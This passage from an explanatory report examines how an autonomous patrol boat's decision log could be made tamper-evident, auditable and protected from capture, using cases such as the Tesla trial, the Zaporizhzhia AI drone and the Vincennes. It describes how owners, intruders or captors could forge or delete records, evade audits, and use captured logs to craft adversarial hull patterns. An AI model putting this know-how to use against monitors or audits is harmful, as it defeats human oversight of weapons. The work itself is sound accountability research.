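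Both sides relied on the same video. Tesla argued that McGee would have had time to react if he had been watching the road. This is plausible, because an attentive driver could have seen the road ending much earlier. The plaintiffs argued that the car had failed to warn him. The data established what the software had detected, but the jury still had to divide responsibility between the driver and the design.

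In August 2025, the jury found Tesla 33% liable and held it responsible for $243 million in damages. The effect of the data on the verdict is hard to separate from the effect of the dispute over it. Marquette Law School's *Jury Awards $242 Million in First Verdict Against Tesla* (2025), in its discussion of the punitive damages, mentions suggestions at trial that Tesla had deleted data. A person familiar with Tesla's thinking told Thadani and Siddiqui that the dispute had probably influenced the verdict significantly. The judge upheld the verdict in February 2026, and the U.S. Chamber of Commerce's *Benavides v. Tesla, Inc* (2026) lists Tesla's appeal as pending.

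The lesson for the patrol boat is to copy the memory before anyone switches on the damaged computer. A copy that neither the operator nor the manufacturer controls would also help, provided investigators could prove that nobody had altered it. Investigators also need a way to decode the data. The hacker said that Tesla had since tightened access so much that he could no longer recover the data from a similar crash. Regulation 157 requires DSSAD data to be readable through a standard port, but Regulation 160 leaves retrieval tools to national or regional rules. A navy could avoid the problem by requiring the manufacturer to supply the file formats and decoding software before the navy accepts the first boat.

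## Making the record tamper-evident

A recorder that survives a crash is good evidence only if investigators can tell whether anyone has changed its contents. Whoever holds a computer can usually change its files, so engineers aim for a tamper-evident record, which lets investigators detect changes but doesn't prevent them.

### Who might change the record

Four parties could have a reason to alter the patrol boat's log after the incident with the fishing vessel:

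| Who | Possible change | What they gain |
|---|---|---|
| The state that operates the boat | Raise the logged score, or delete a warning that the operator ignored | Less blame for its crew and commanders |
| The manufacturer | Remove an error message, or change the recorded software version | Protection from lawsuits and lost contracts |
| An intruder in the boat's network | Delete the traces of the break-in | The crew gets the blame |
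| A captor | Invent or alter entries, such as the mission file | Evidence for an accusation against the boat's owner |

Outsiders often cannot tell whether a captor's evidence is genuine. In December 2025, Russia accused Ukraine of sending 91 drones to attack a residence of President Putin, according to Free Malaysia Today's *Russia hands US ‘proof’ of Ukrainian strike attempt on Putin’s residence* (2026). The Moscow Times (2026) reports that an unnamed US official said the CIA believed Ukraine had aimed at a military site elsewhere in the region. Russia then said it had extracted a flight mission file from a downed drone's navigation unit, and gave the purported evidence to a US military attaché.

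If Ukraine had given a neutral party a hash of every mission file before launch, a matching hash would have confirmed that the Russian file was genuine. Without a match, either Russia could have altered the file or Ukraine could have left its hash out of the deposit.

### A chain of three entries

A separate hash for each log entry gives little protection, because someone who changes an entry can also replace its hash. In a hash chain, each hash also depends on the one before:

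new hash = *H*(previous hash, entry)

A toy version of *H*, small enough to work by hand, is

new hash = last three digits of (21 × previous hash + 37 × entry)

Suppose the boat's log has three entries and the chain starts from 0. Someone later changes the fishing vessel's score from 0.93 to 0.97 to make the operator's decision to confirm the target look more reasonable.

| Entry | Number in the formula | Original hash | Correct hash after the edit |
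|---|---|---|---|
| Random draw for the route: 0.62 | 62 | 294 | 294 |
| Score: 0.93, changed to 0.97 | 93, changed to 97 | 615 | 763 |
| Operator pressed "confirm" after 4.0 seconds | 40 | 395 | 503 |

If the forger changes only the score, the second hash is wrong, because the log has 615 but the formula gives 763. Replacing 615 with 763 makes the third hash wrong. The forger has to recompute every later hash, which changes the last one from 395 to 503.

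The toy formula is too weak for real use, because a forger who also changed the operator's delay from 4.0 to 95.6 seconds would bring the last hash back to 395 and make the operator look more careful. Real hash functions have so many possible outputs that finding such a substitute should be impractical.

Haeberlen, Aditya and colleagues (2010), in *Accountable Virtual Machines*, use a slightly longer formula:

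*h*_i = *H*(*h*_(i−1), *s*_i, *t*_i, *H*(*c*_i))

Here *s* is the entry's sequence number, *t* is its type and *c* is its contents. The chain includes only a hash of the contents, so investigators can check the links even if some of the contents are gone. The boat's ring buffer could therefore overwrite old camera frames without breaking the chain. The network reads 40 frames every second, and their hashes, at 32 bytes each, take up 37 megabytes per patrol. If someone later finds a copy of a lost frame, investigators can check it against its hash.

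### Why the owner's copy proves little

A navy that holds the only copy of the chain can change the score and recompute everything after it. A laptop could recompute 288,000 entries, one for each cycle of an eight-hour patrol, in about a second. The navy could also delete entries from the end. Without the third entry, the chain ends at 615 and every remaining link is still correct.

*Network Intrusion Forensic Detection System with Explainable Artificial Intelligence* (2026) describes hash chaining as the most widely used way to protect digital evidence, because it requires few resources for the protection it gives. The paper warns that an administrator can still tamper with a registry of hashes kept on a single system.

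The remedy is to give the latest hash to someone outside the navy. If an inspector received 395 on the evening of the incident, the navy can no longer present a chain that ends in 503 or 615. The boat could radio its latest hash once a minute with a digital signature, a code that only the boat's secret key can produce but anyone can check. At about 96 bytes per message, this would use 46 kilobytes per patrol. Someone who controlled the boat could still change entries made since the last transmission.

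In the Tesla case, the server's confirmation on the car's computer showed that the company had received the data. A deposited hash serves a similar purpose, but it also makes later changes to the data detectable.

An owner can keep two versions of a log and give a different hash to each inspector. Inspectors therefore have to compare the hashes they receive, or the owner has to publish them where everyone sees the same ones, such as in a newspaper. *Agent Flight Recorder* (2026) describes AI agent logs anchored on a blockchain, a ledger that many computers hold jointly. It points out that Amazon's integrity checks for its cloud logs require trust in Amazon, so they can't be relied on if Amazon is a party to the dispute.

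A deposited hash shows that a record has not changed since the deposit, but not that the record was true.

### Proving one entry without revealing the rest

Checking one entry against the end of a chain requires every link after it. For a random entry among 80 million, that means about 40 million hashes, or 800 megabytes. In *Efficient Data Structures for Tamper-Evident Logging*, Crosby and Wallach (2009) reduced the proof to about 3 kilobytes by arranging the hashes in a tree.

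For four entries, the software hashes each entry and then combines the hashes in pairs:

*H*12 = *H*(*H*1, *H*2)

*H*34 = *H*(*H*3, *H*4)

root = *H*(*H*12, *H*34)

Suppose an inspector has the root and asks to see entry 2, the fishing vessel's score. The navy supplies entry 2, *H*1 and *H*34. The inspector hashes entry 2 to get *H*2, combines it with *H*1 to get *H*12, and combines that with *H*34. If the result matches the root, entry 2 was in the log in that position. The inspector does not see the other three entries. Doubling the size of the log adds only about one hash to the proof.

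The inspector can guess a short entry from its hash. If entry 1 is just the letter of a route, the inspector can hash A, B and C and see which one matches *H*1. Adding a long random number to each entry before hashing it prevents this.

The root changes as the log grows, so the navy also has to prove that the log at 22:00 still includes everything it contained at 21:00. It does this by supplying hashes from the parts the two trees share. If the navy has rewritten an earlier entry, it can't produce a valid proof. An inspector has to ask for the proof, though. Crosby and Wallach stress that a log owner who knows nobody will check a particular root can tamper with the entries it covers.

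The navy can also use the tree to prove that a list is complete. Suppose the boat flags every entry in which the software selects a target, and each branch of the tree carries a flag if anything below it does. The navy can then show an inspector all the flagged entries and prove that the other branches contain none. The inspector would learn how many vessels the software selected that evening without seeing the rest of the patrol's record.

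Crosby and Wallach's prototype added 1,750 entries per second on one processor core, and 10,500 when other hardware did the signing. The patrol boat would need far fewer. *Agent Flight Recorder* credits Certificate Transparency, a system of public logs for the certificates that identify websites, with establishing this kind of proof in practice.

### Keys that change after every entry

The boat can't deposit hashes while someone is jamming its radio. Schneier and Kelsey, in *Cryptographic Support for Secure Logs on Untrusted Machines*, designed a way in the late 1990s to protect what a machine has already logged when an attacker seizes it:

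- Before the patrol, the boat and a trusted computer on shore share a secret key, *A*0.
- For the first entry, the boat uses *A*0 to compute an authentication code from the hash chain. Nobody can compute this code without the key.
- The boat hashes *A*0 to get the next key, *A*1, and permanently erases *A*0.
- It uses *A*1 for the second entry, hashes it to get *A*2, erases *A*1 and continues in the same way.

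Hashing works in only one direction. A captor who finds *A*500 in the boat's memory can't calculate *A*499 or any earlier key, and so can't produce a valid code for an altered score in entry 400. The computer on shore still has *A*0, so it can regenerate every key and check every code. Schneier and Kelsey also derive a separate encryption key for each entry, so the captor can't read the earlier entries.

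The captor can still delete entries. The shore computer will detect the loss, but only if the navy gets the log back or the boat makes contact again. The captor can also use the current key to continue the log with false entries that pass every check. Schneier and Kelsey call this the main limitation of their method. An attacker could wait several hours and then log a fake attack, so that investigators misjudge when the machine was captured.

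All of this depends on erasing each old key completely. The boat should keep its keys in working memory, because a storage drive may retain copies of deleted data.

If the navy owns the shore computer, it has *A*0 and can forge the entire log even though the keys change. An outside inspector could hold *A*0 instead. Later designs use signing keys that change in a similar way, so anyone can check the log without being able to forge it. But if the navy generated the first signing key, it could have kept a copy.

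Schneier and Kelsey also suggest that machines store each other's hashes. When two patrol boats meet, each could log the other's latest hash. Anyone who then rewrote one boat's earlier entries would have to alter the other boat's log too. This would be most useful on a joint patrol by two countries, because a navy that owned both boats could alter both logs.

### Re-executing a machine to check its owner

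Replay alone can't show what someone else's machine did, because the owner can invent a log that replays perfectly. Haeberlen and colleagues combined replay with a tamper-evident log to close this gap. Their accountable virtual machine is a simulated computer that runs inside a real one and records everything that enters it. If Alice relies on a machine that Bob controls, the check works like this:

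- Alice and Bob agree on an exact copy of the software.
- Bob runs it in the virtual machine, which logs every message and every other input, with precise timing.
- Each message that the machine sends carries a signed hash of the log so far, and the recipients keep these hashes.
- Alice gets the log from Bob and checks it against the hashes.
- She re-executes her own copy of the software from the log. If its outputs differ from the logged ones, she can give the evidence to a third party, who can repeat the check.

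Alice doesn't have to trust Bob's recorder. If his machine sent a message that the agreed software could not have produced, no log he invents will make the replay succeed.

The researchers tested the system on Counter-Strike, an online shooting game, with three players. They examined 26 cheating programs from internet forums and concluded that an audit would detect all of them, because a player had to install each one inside the virtual machine. They tried four in actual games. The audits detected all four, and the honest players passed.

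Only 4 of the 26 cheats would be detectable no matter how a cheater implemented them. One type gives a player unlimited ammunition, which is detectable because in a correct run of the game a player can't fire more shots than they have. An automatic aiming program could escape detection, because a skilled cheater could run it outside the virtual machine and feed its movements in as if they came from the mouse.

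| Measure | Ordinary computer | Accountable virtual machine |
|---|---|---|
| Frames per second | 158 | 137 |
| Network round trip | 0.19 milliseconds | About 5 milliseconds |
| Data sent by the computer hosting the game | 22 kilobits per second | 215.5 kilobits per second |
| Log, after compression | None | 148 megabytes per hour |
| Time to audit a 37-minute log | Not possible | 34 minutes |

Recording the run for replay caused most of the slowdown, and making the log tamper-evident added little. When players limited the frame rate, the game waited by repeatedly reading the clock, which made the log grow 18 times as fast. The researchers fixed this by slightly delaying repeated readings.

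The audit can check part of a run by starting from a saved snapshot, but it may miss an earlier fault that changed the machine's state. Random sampling therefore works better for the boat's neural network, which scores each image independently, than for the contact tracker, where one wrong step can affect everything after it.

### Honest machines that fail the audit

The audit treats any discrepancy as a fault. Haeberlen and colleagues could do this because their virtual machine used a single processor core, where recording the timing of outside events is enough to reproduce even the races between threads. They guarantee that an honest machine always passes, but only if the agreed software gives the same result for the same recorded inputs.

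The boat's GPU may not meet that requirement, and a rounding difference in a single score would then make the audit report a fault although nobody did anything wrong. Three contacts scored ten times a second produce 864,000 scores in eight hours. If rounding changed only one score in a million, an honest boat would still fail 58% of its audits:

1 − (1 − 0.000001)^864,000 = 0.58

A false alarm of this kind is worse than an ordinary replay failure because the signed log makes it look like proof of guilt. The boat's auditors would need to use bit-exact routines or check the network separately.

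A successful audit shows only that the boat ran the agreed software. If that software mistakes fishing vessels for targets, the replay will repeat the mistake and the boat will still pass.

Re-execution can also be slow. *The Efficient Server Audit Problem, Deduplicated Re-execution, and the Web* (Tan, Yu and colleagues, 2017) describes a method that audits web servers 5.6 to 10.9 times faster than simple re-execution by running similar requests together and doing their common steps only once. The boat would probably gain much less, because the numbers in every camera frame are different. The method also needs an accurate outside record of everything that entered and left the server, and few people outside a navy could keep such a record for a warship.

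Trusted hardware is another option. *Hardware-rooted attestation for AI-agent evidence* (2026) compares an ordinary tamper-evident log to a crew's own logbook. A flight recorder is more credible because its manufacturer seals it and an independent investigator opens it. The paper proposes adding a protected chip that measures the software writing the log, so that an outside examiner can check it. The examiner then has to trust the chip's manufacturer, which may be difficult if it is in a rival country.

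### The glass-box proposal

The physicists Gubrud and Altmann (2013) applied the same idea to arms control in *Compliance Measures for an Autonomous Weapons Convention*. They considered how to verify a treaty that bans autonomous weapons but allows remotely controlled ones. Both kinds can use the same hardware, so a state could switch between them by changing the software. Inspecting the code would be too intrusive, and the state could replace it after the inspectors left. They therefore proposed checking, after an attack, whether a person had ordered it.

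Their "glass box" is a physical device whose hardware and software everyone can examine. One box sits at the operator's console and another on the weapon.

| | At the console | On the weapon |
|---|---|---|
| Full record, which the state keeps | Video and data shown to the operator, video of the operator's hands and view of the console, commands, and codes identifying the operator and commander | Data that the weapon produced |
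| Contents of the glass box | Hash of the console record, and the time of the command to attack | Hash of the weapon's data, the time of firing, and a copy of the console's hash and time |
| What inspectors collect | The hash and time | The hashes and times |

The console record covers a short period ending with the commands to select and attack the target. The record's hash and time together form a "use of force identifier". Immediately after the attack, the console sends this identifier to the weapon over their ordinary radio link. The weapon's box should detect the shot with its own sensor, through a signal from the weapon, or both.

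Inspectors visit periodically to download the boxes' contents and check that the boxes are working and properly installed. No one can learn about tactics or equipment from the hashes, even by stealing the inspectors' database. After a suspicious attack, the inspectors ask the state for the full record and compare its hash with the one they hold. The state can choose which verified details to reveal.

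Suppose the patrol boat carried a remotely controlled gun. The operator gave the command at 21:04:10.0 and the gun fired at 21:04:10.3. The command came first, as it must if it caused the shot, and the identifier in the gun's box shows that the console and the gun were in contact around that time.

The comparison requires accurate clocks. If the gun's clock is half a second slow, it records the shot at 21:04:09.8, and a properly controlled attack looks autonomous. If the clock is half a second fast, a gun that fired 0.3 seconds before the command appears to have fired after it. The clocks must agree more closely than the shortest delay between a command and a shot.

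Correct timing doesn't prove that a person made a real decision, because an operator could press a button for every target the software proposed. Gubrud and Altmann's treaty would forbid this, because it requires the commander to have enough information to judge a target without relying on machine recognition. If the operator confirmed the fishing vessel only because the screen displayed "target, 0.93", the glass box would correctly record a human command, but the attack would still break the rule. Inspectors would have to work that out from the video.

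The proposed record supports playback, but it lacks most of what re-execution needs.

### Altmann's later defence

Altmann (2024), in *Verification Is Possible*, argues that inspectors can check an AI weapon's attacks afterwards, though he agrees that they can't establish in advance that it is unable to attack by itself. He was replying to the view, expressed by a US national security commission, that arms control for AI weapons is "currently technically unverifiable". Armed forces already record remotely controlled attacks routinely, so the hashes and glass boxes would add little to the cost.

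The later version fills in several details:

- Inspectors can collect hashes through a secure connection as well as during visits.
- They request full records months after an attack, when the information no longer matters to the fighting.
- They choose attacks at random or because something looks wrong, such as a reaction too fast for a human or more groups of drones than the available operators could control.
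- A weapon that destroys itself in the attack first sends its data to the control station, which computes and stores both hashes.

The last arrangement is weaker than a box on the weapon because both hashes come from equipment at the same station. It also needs a working radio link just before the attack.

Altmann calls for simulations, hardware tests and a systematic study of how states might cheat. The larger obstacle is political, because no binding international law governs the use of autonomous weapons, according to GIGA (2026), a German research institute, so no treaty organisation exists to collect the hashes. Altmann suggests that states could start voluntarily, with a trusted intermediary holding the hashes.

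### False inputs, closed files and unrecorded weapons

A hash protects false data as well as true data. Someone who fed old video to the boat's cameras would get a record with valid hashes of events that never happened. Haeberlen and colleagues acknowledge the same weakness in their system and suggest keyboards that sign each keystroke. Cameras could likewise sign each frame, which would expose video substituted through the cable. But a signing camera pointed at a screen would still produce a valid signature, so investigators would need to compare the boat's record with independent evidence, such as another ship's radar or satellite images.

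*Autonomous Strike UAVs for Counterterrorism Missions* (2024) proposes a tamper-proof black box that stores every sensor reading and every resulting action on a blockchain-style ledger. This would provide more of the inputs needed for re-execution than the glass box does. However, the box is also the drone's command centre, so an intruder who took it over could control both the drone's behaviour and the record of it. A ledger held on one drone also lacks the outside copies that make a blockchain hard to rewrite.

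A state that refuses to open its files is harder to deal with, because inspectors can't reconstruct a record from its hash. The hash does prevent the state from claiming later that no record existed, but the state can still say that the file contains secrets or was destroyed in a fire. In Haeberlen and colleagues' system, other machines stop communicating with one that doesn't produce its log. A treaty would need an equivalent penalty, such as treating an unexplained refusal as a violation.

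Log trees would make refusal harder to justify, since the state could prove a few entries without disclosing the rest. The treaty could also require states to deposit encrypted copies of their records and divide the decryption key among several countries. Schneier and Kelsey suggest similarly dividing a log's first key among several machines, so that a minimum number of them must cooperate to recover it. States might object that enough of the countries holding parts of the key could secretly agree to read the records.

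Weapons without a glass box leave no hash. The proposal requires states to register every remotely operated weapon, but a state that wanted to break the treaty could leave some unregistered. Numbering the identifiers and chaining them together would reveal if the state deleted one, but not if it carried out an attack that no box recorded. Inspectors could discover such an attack only if they had outside evidence of it and found no matching identifier.

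Kallenborn (2025), in *Verifying Who Pulled the Trigger*, describes how to gather this evidence without the state's cooperation. Sensors near the fighting might show that drones reacted faster than people could, or that a large group adapted to events without enough operators to direct it. Investigators can also examine downed drones. A drone with no means of receiving commands probably operated autonomously, and one without a specialised AI chip probably did not.

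These clues are less conclusive than a matching hash. A drone with an AI chip may still have had a human operator, and a large group of drones may have followed routes programmed in advance. Kallenborn also warns that military drones may destroy themselves or encrypt their data to keep it from investigators and enemies.

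## When the platform and its records are captured

If an enemy captures the patrol boat with its records intact, the enemy can replay the fishing-vessel decision as well as any investigator. The navy therefore has a strong reason to make the log unreadable or destroy it, but investigators have an equally strong reason to want it kept.

### What a complete log gives an enemy

A captor can learn a lot without rerunning anything. The boat's track shows where it was launched and which routes it takes. Its settings include the 0.90 threshold, and the network's list of labels shows which kinds of vessel it recognises. The captor can plot the logged scores against distance to work out how far away the boat can recognise a vessel, and how much fog or darkness shortens that range.

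Armies look for this kind of data. In *Военный "Востока"*, published on the Russian state news site Vesti, Petrov (2026) quotes a soldier whose unit collects the "brains" of downed Ukrainian drones. The soldier says specialists will examine them because they may still hold records of where the drones took off, but he gives no example of a launch point found this way.

The captor can also use re-execution to test countermeasures. It takes a recorded frame of one of its own armed boats, adds a pattern to the hull in the image, and runs the network again. A computer that scores 40 frames a second can try about 3.5 million altered images a day. The captor can then paint a real boat with whichever pattern brought the score furthest below 0.90. It could also look for changes that push a harmless vessel above 0.90, to provoke an attack on civilians.

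The captor can run these tests with only the network, but the log makes them more reliable. The logged frames show how vessels look through the boat's own cameras in real weather, and the captor can use the logged scores to check that the captured software is running correctly.

### The Zaporizhzhia strike

On 6 July 2026, a Molniya, a small Russian attack drone, flew towards a petrol station in the Ukrainian city of Zaporizhzhia, hit a wall and exploded, killing three people. The main account is a New York Times article, *A drone killed three Ukrainians. It was guided entirely by AI* (Kramer, 2026). Ukrainian commanders, drone experts and the forensic team told Kramer that people had programmed the drone to fly to that petrol station. Near the station, its software chose the exact object to hit, most likely the propane tanks.

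Ukrainian officials said the drone's computer, an Nvidia Jetson Orin module, was unencrypted. They found terrain images that the drone used to follow landmarks, and code showing which kinds of target it could recognise, including propane tanks.

Some of the published evidence comes from other drones. Meduza's *NYT* (2026), a summary of Kramer's article, notes that the article does not show the wreckage of the drone that killed the three people. DroneXL's *Nvidia Chip Guided the Russian AI Drone That Killed Three Ukrainians* (2026) also reports an earlier find.

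| Finding | Which drone | Who reported it |
|---|---|---|
| Terrain images and target types on an unencrypted module | The drone in the fatal attack, according to Kramer and Meduza | Ukrainian officials |
| Nvidia module, no antenna | The fatal drone and others that struck the city | Ukrainian commanders and investigators |
| No radio transmissions | The group of about six that included the fatal drone | Ukrainian officials and experts |
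| Nvidia module confirmed from photographs | Two other drones that had failed to explode | Nvidia |
| Camera and computer, no control antenna | A Molniya used shortly before the fatal attack | Serhii Beskrestnov, an adviser to Ukraine's defence minister |

The Insider is vaguer about which drone held the readable module. This matters because an intact drone is much easier to examine than one that has exploded.

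None of these accounts mentions a log of the decision, and the words "most likely" suggest that the investigators did not have one. Without a log, they cannot tell whether the software had already chosen a tank when the drone hit the wall, or whether it had detected the people nearby. The accounts don't mention recorded camera frames either. Without those frames, engineers could still run the recovered code on other pictures of the petrol station, but they would not be replaying the flight.

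Several clues together suggest that the drone was autonomous. A drone without an antenna might be piloted through a fibre-optic cable, although none of the accounts mentions one. It might also, as DroneXL notes, fly to programmed coordinates. Code for recognising propane tanks makes both explanations less likely, because neither kind of drone would need it. DroneXL goes too far in calling the code proof of what the hardware was doing, since a drone with this capability may not have used it on a particular flight. The evidence also comes almost entirely from one side in the war, and Nvidia confirmed only the make of the module.

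Even so, the readable contents made a large difference. In August 2026, Defence Intelligence of Ukraine's *Nvidia Jetson microcomputer found in russia's new Monochrome missile* (2026) reported the same kind of module in a Russian cruise missile but said only that it "may indicate" the use of AI. In November, Militarnyi's *NVIDIA Modules Used in Multiple Types of Russian AI-Powered Drones and Missiles* (2026) was more definite about the Molniya, stating that no human took part in the final choice of object.

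The same contents were useful to Ukraine's air defences. Defenders who know that a drone is looking for propane tanks can cover or disguise the tanks, and the terrain images may show which route the drones will take. If Russia had encrypted the module, Ukraine would have had neither this information nor the best evidence that software had picked the target.

### Earlier captures

The best-documented loss of this kind involved a crewed aircraft, a US Navy EP-3E surveillance plane that landed on China's Hainan Island in 2001 after colliding with a Chinese fighter. According to the Naval History and Heritage Command's *EP-3 Collision, Crew Detainment, Release, and Homecoming*, the crew began destroying classified material as soon as the pilot decided to land there, but China still obtained a large amount of it.

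A secret US damage assessment, published as The Intercept's *10th Anniversary Edition EP 3 Damage Assessment*, also concluded that sensitive interception equipment and large volumes of technical data were left exposed despite the crew's efforts. This is strong evidence because the United States was admitting its own loss. The assessment rated the damage to cryptographic devices as low, mainly because their designers had assumed an enemy would capture some of them. CBS News reports that investigators also recommended regular practice in emergency destruction.

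Iran's capture of an American RQ-170 stealth drone in December 2011 is harder to assess. Iran clearly had the aircraft, but most of what is known about the data comes from General Amir Ali Hajizadeh of the Revolutionary Guard. In April 2012, he said that Iranian experts had recovered even some of the erased data, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Iran says it has taken data from U.S. drone* (2012). As proof, he described a flight over Osama bin Laden's compound in Pakistan and gave the dates when the drone went to California for technical work and then to Kandahar, Afghanistan.

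American sources replied in Iran Times' *US says that's baloney* that Hajizadeh had cited only flight and maintenance records, which would not be encrypted because the ground staff who use them don't have the codes. The Associated Press (2012) reported that he claimed in December 2012 that Iran had decoded all the drone's data. emptywheel's *Iran Claims to Have Decoded All Data From Captured ScanEagle and RQ-170* found that his description of the drone's missions conflicted with accounts in the US press. Iranian television later broadcast video that it said came from the drone, according to East Idaho News' *Iran Says It Has Recovered Data from Captured US Drone*.

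Iran may well have read some unprotected files, but none of this shows that it broke encryption. If the American sources were right, ordinary maintenance records were enough to reveal where the drone had been. The patrol boat's repair history therefore needs protection too.

### A log that the boat can write but not read

In public-key encryption, anyone with the public key can encrypt data, but only the holder of the private key can decrypt it. If the boat carries only the public key and the private key stays ashore, the boat can write a log that neither it nor its captor can read afterwards.

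PX4's *Log Encryption* describes a working version for drones:

- At the start of each log, the autopilot generates a new random key for a fast cipher.
- It encrypts this key with the owner's public key and stores the result at the start of the log file.
- It encrypts the flight data with the fast cipher and adds them to the file.
- After the flight, the owner uses the private key to recover the log's own key, and uses that to decrypt the data.

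PX4 leaves log encryption off by default, and users have to build their own version of the autopilot software to get it. According to a reply in the forum thread *Does ArduPilot support log encryption?*, ArduPilot has no equivalent. The reply argues that an attacker who holds the hardware can decrypt logs or forge signed ones. That is a fair objection to any key that stays on the drone, but it does not apply to decrypting a finished PX4 log if the autopilot has wiped that log's key from memory.

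The objection about forgery is stronger, because a captor can use the public key to encrypt a false log. The boat therefore also needs the changing authentication keys that Schneier and Kelsey designed.

Capture also exposes the log that the boat is writing at the time, because its key is still in memory. If one file covers the whole patrol, the captor may be able to read all eight hours, but starting a new file with a new key every minute limits the captor to at most the last minute. With PX4's type of public key, each encrypted key takes 256 bytes, so the keys for the whole patrol take 123 kilobytes. The boat can still overwrite old frames in its ring buffer, since it doesn't have to read them first.

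Even when a PX4 log is encrypted, the timestamp at the start of the file is readable, and the file's size gives a rough idea of how long the flight lasted. The private key also becomes a target. PX4's instructions explain how to put it on a private log-analysis server to decrypt logs automatically. Anyone who broke into that server could read every captured log encrypted for that key.

### Losing power, erasing and sending away

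The boat also has files that it must read during the patrol, such as maps and the network's weights. It can encrypt these and keep the key only in working memory, which loses its contents without power. If the boat sinks or its battery fails, the captor gets only encrypted data from the drive. But this method doesn't protect a boat captured while running. Memory chips can also keep their contents for some seconds after the power goes off, and for longer when they are very cold.

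This also makes the boat less reliable. If the computer restarts during a patrol, it loses the key to its own network. The boat then has to get the key by radio or from a protected chip, and a captor can attack the chip.

Erasing data on capture can protect a boat that is still running, provided something triggers the erasure in time. The trigger could be an opened casing, a position far from the planned route or an operator's command. Overwriting a 1-terabyte drive at 500 megabytes per second takes 33 minutes, so it is much better to encrypt the drive from the start and erase only its 32-byte key. Jamming can block the operator's command, and a collision can destroy the circuit that does the erasing. False alarms are also a risk, because if a wave breaks open the casing and the boat erases its network, it can no longer do its job.

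Sending data home and deleting the local copy leaves less to capture. The Iran Times reported that, according to officials, the RQ-170 worked roughly like this, transmitting what it saw to a central base. But the boat's radio link is too slow for raw frames, an enemy can jam it, and transmissions could reveal the boat's position. Deleting a file may not remove its contents, as the recovery of the Tesla data showed, so the boat should encrypt the local copy before deleting it.

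Storing less data reveals less to whoever captures the platform, but it also limits what investigators can replay. Another reply in the ArduPilot thread suggests that users worried about their logs switch logging off, since a drone can fly without it, but the owner would then have no logs to investigate.

### What has to stay usable on board

None of these methods fully protects the network, the threshold or the current random-number key, because the boat needs them to make its next decision. A protected chip could decrypt the weights and run the network internally, which would make the weights harder to copy, but a captor could still show images to the boat's cameras and watch what it did.

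The boat uses a counter-based generator, so a captor who has the key can compute the draw for any decision, past or future. If the whole fleet used the same key, capturing one boat would expose the routes of all the others. Each boat therefore needs a new key for each patrol.

The navy can limit the damage further by replacing the key after every decision:

new key = *H*(old key, new hardware reading)

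As in Schneier and Kelsey's method, the boat hashes the old key and then erases it, so a captor can't work backwards to earlier draws. The hardware reading protects later draws from someone who secretly copied the key and left the boat running, because that person doesn't know the next reading. The recorder has to save every reading in the encrypted log so that investigators can regenerate the draws. Each component also needs its own series of keys, because otherwise the order in which threads run would affect the draws.

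The neural network is harder to replace than a cryptographic key. Every boat in the fleet probably uses the same weights, so a countermeasure that works against the captured boat will work against the rest until the navy retrains the network.

### Keeping secrets without destroying evidence

If the boat erases everything when an enemy boards it, the enemy learns little, but nobody can replay the fishing-vessel decision either. The navy may welcome that. It could say it erased the log for security, and outsiders would find it hard to prove another motive.

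| Approach | What the captor can read | What investigators need | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leave everything readable | Everything | The captured computer | The captor can use the data or alter them |
| Erase everything | Very little, if the erasure works | A copy made earlier | Decisions made without a radio link are lost |
| Encrypt the log for the owner | At most the file still open | The file and the owner's help | Either the captor or the owner can refuse |
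| Encrypt the log for the owner and an inspector | At most the file still open | The file and help from either of them | The owner has to trust the inspector |
| Keep the record at home and deposit its hash | Nothing from the hash | The owner's record | Covers only data that reached home |

Gubrud and Altmann's treaty proposal uses the last approach, which suits remotely controlled weapons because their control stations already hold most of the record. But an autonomous boat that is out of contact keeps its most important evidence on board.

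Encrypting the log for two readers is the better choice for such a boat. The boat encrypts each file's key twice, once with the navy's public key and once with the inspector's, which adds 256 bytes per minute. If the navy doesn't want one inspector to be able to decrypt the log alone, it can divide the inspector's private key among several countries. The navy can also cooperate without giving up its own private key by releasing only the file keys for the minutes between the last checkpoint and the decision.

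The boat can then safely erase anything that has an exact copy ashore. This includes the network, the maps and the software, as long as the navy archived the versions the boat carried. Investigators can check the archived copies against hashes deposited before the patrol.

The boat can also erase the key to the file it is writing, because the file already starts with encrypted copies of that key. The erase command must not erase the encrypted log itself, which holds the only record of the camera frames and the order of events.

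This arrangement still depends on the captor handing over the file. A captor that wants to accuse the navy has a reason to hand it over, but one that staged the incident may prefer to withhold or destroy it. The navy could also program the erase command to delete more than it admitted. Inspectors should therefore test the command on a boat before deployment and check that the log survives.

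## What recorded data showed in the Vincennes and Patriot shoot-downs

Military investigators have reconstructed several attacks in which crews and partly automated weapons mistook a harmless aircraft for a threat. They had to compare what the machines recorded with what people remembered, much as investigators would with the patrol boat, although these weapons did not use neural networks or choose at random.

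### The Vincennes, second by second

On 3 July 1988, the US cruiser Vincennes was fighting Iranian gunboats near the Strait of Hormuz when an Iran Air Airbus took off on a scheduled flight to Dubai from Bandar Abbas, an airport that military aircraft also used. Seven minutes later, the ship shot down the airliner, killing everyone on board, about 290 people. The crew believed they had destroyed an F-14 fighter.

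The main account of the Vincennes shoot-down is the Department of Defense's *Formal Investigation into the Circumstances Surrounding the Downing of Iran Air Flight* (1988), by a team under Rear Admiral William Fogarty. The ship's combat system, Aegis, had recorded data from its radar, command and weapons computers on magnetic tape. A courier took the tapes off the ship on 5 July under chain of custody. The Navy's weapons centre in Dahlgren, Virginia, signed for them the next day and copied everything except a small part of one non-critical tape.

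The Dahlgren analysts used the tapes to recover the second-by-second position, speed and altitude of every aircraft the ship was tracking. They also recovered most operators' "button actions" and the information available on those operators' screens.

The identification signals mattered most. A ship can query an aircraft by radio, and the aircraft's transponder replies with a code. Mode II codes are military. Mode III codes are for air traffic control, but military aircraft send them too. In the table, times are Greenwich time and distances are in nautical miles from the ship.

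| Time | What the tapes show about the airliner | What the crew did |
|---|---|---|
| 06:47 | 47 miles away at 900 feet, sending Mode III code 6760 | Labelled it "unknown, assumed enemy", the rule for all aircraft from Iran |
| 06:50 | 34 miles, 6,160 feet, still sending only 6760 | An operator reported Mode II code 1100 and a possible F-14 |
| 06:51 | 29 miles, 7,000 feet | Told the regional commander that the ship would fire at 20 miles unless the aircraft turned away |
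| 06:52 | 20 miles, about 10,000 feet | The captain decided to hold fire for the moment |
| 06:53:45 | About 15 miles, above 11,000 feet | An operator soon began reporting that the aircraft was descending |
| 06:54:05 | About 12 miles, above 12,000 feet | The captain turned the firing key |
| 06:54:22 | 10 miles, 12,950 feet | The first missile left the ship |
| 06:54:43 | 8 miles, 13,500 feet | The first missile hit, and the second followed a second later |

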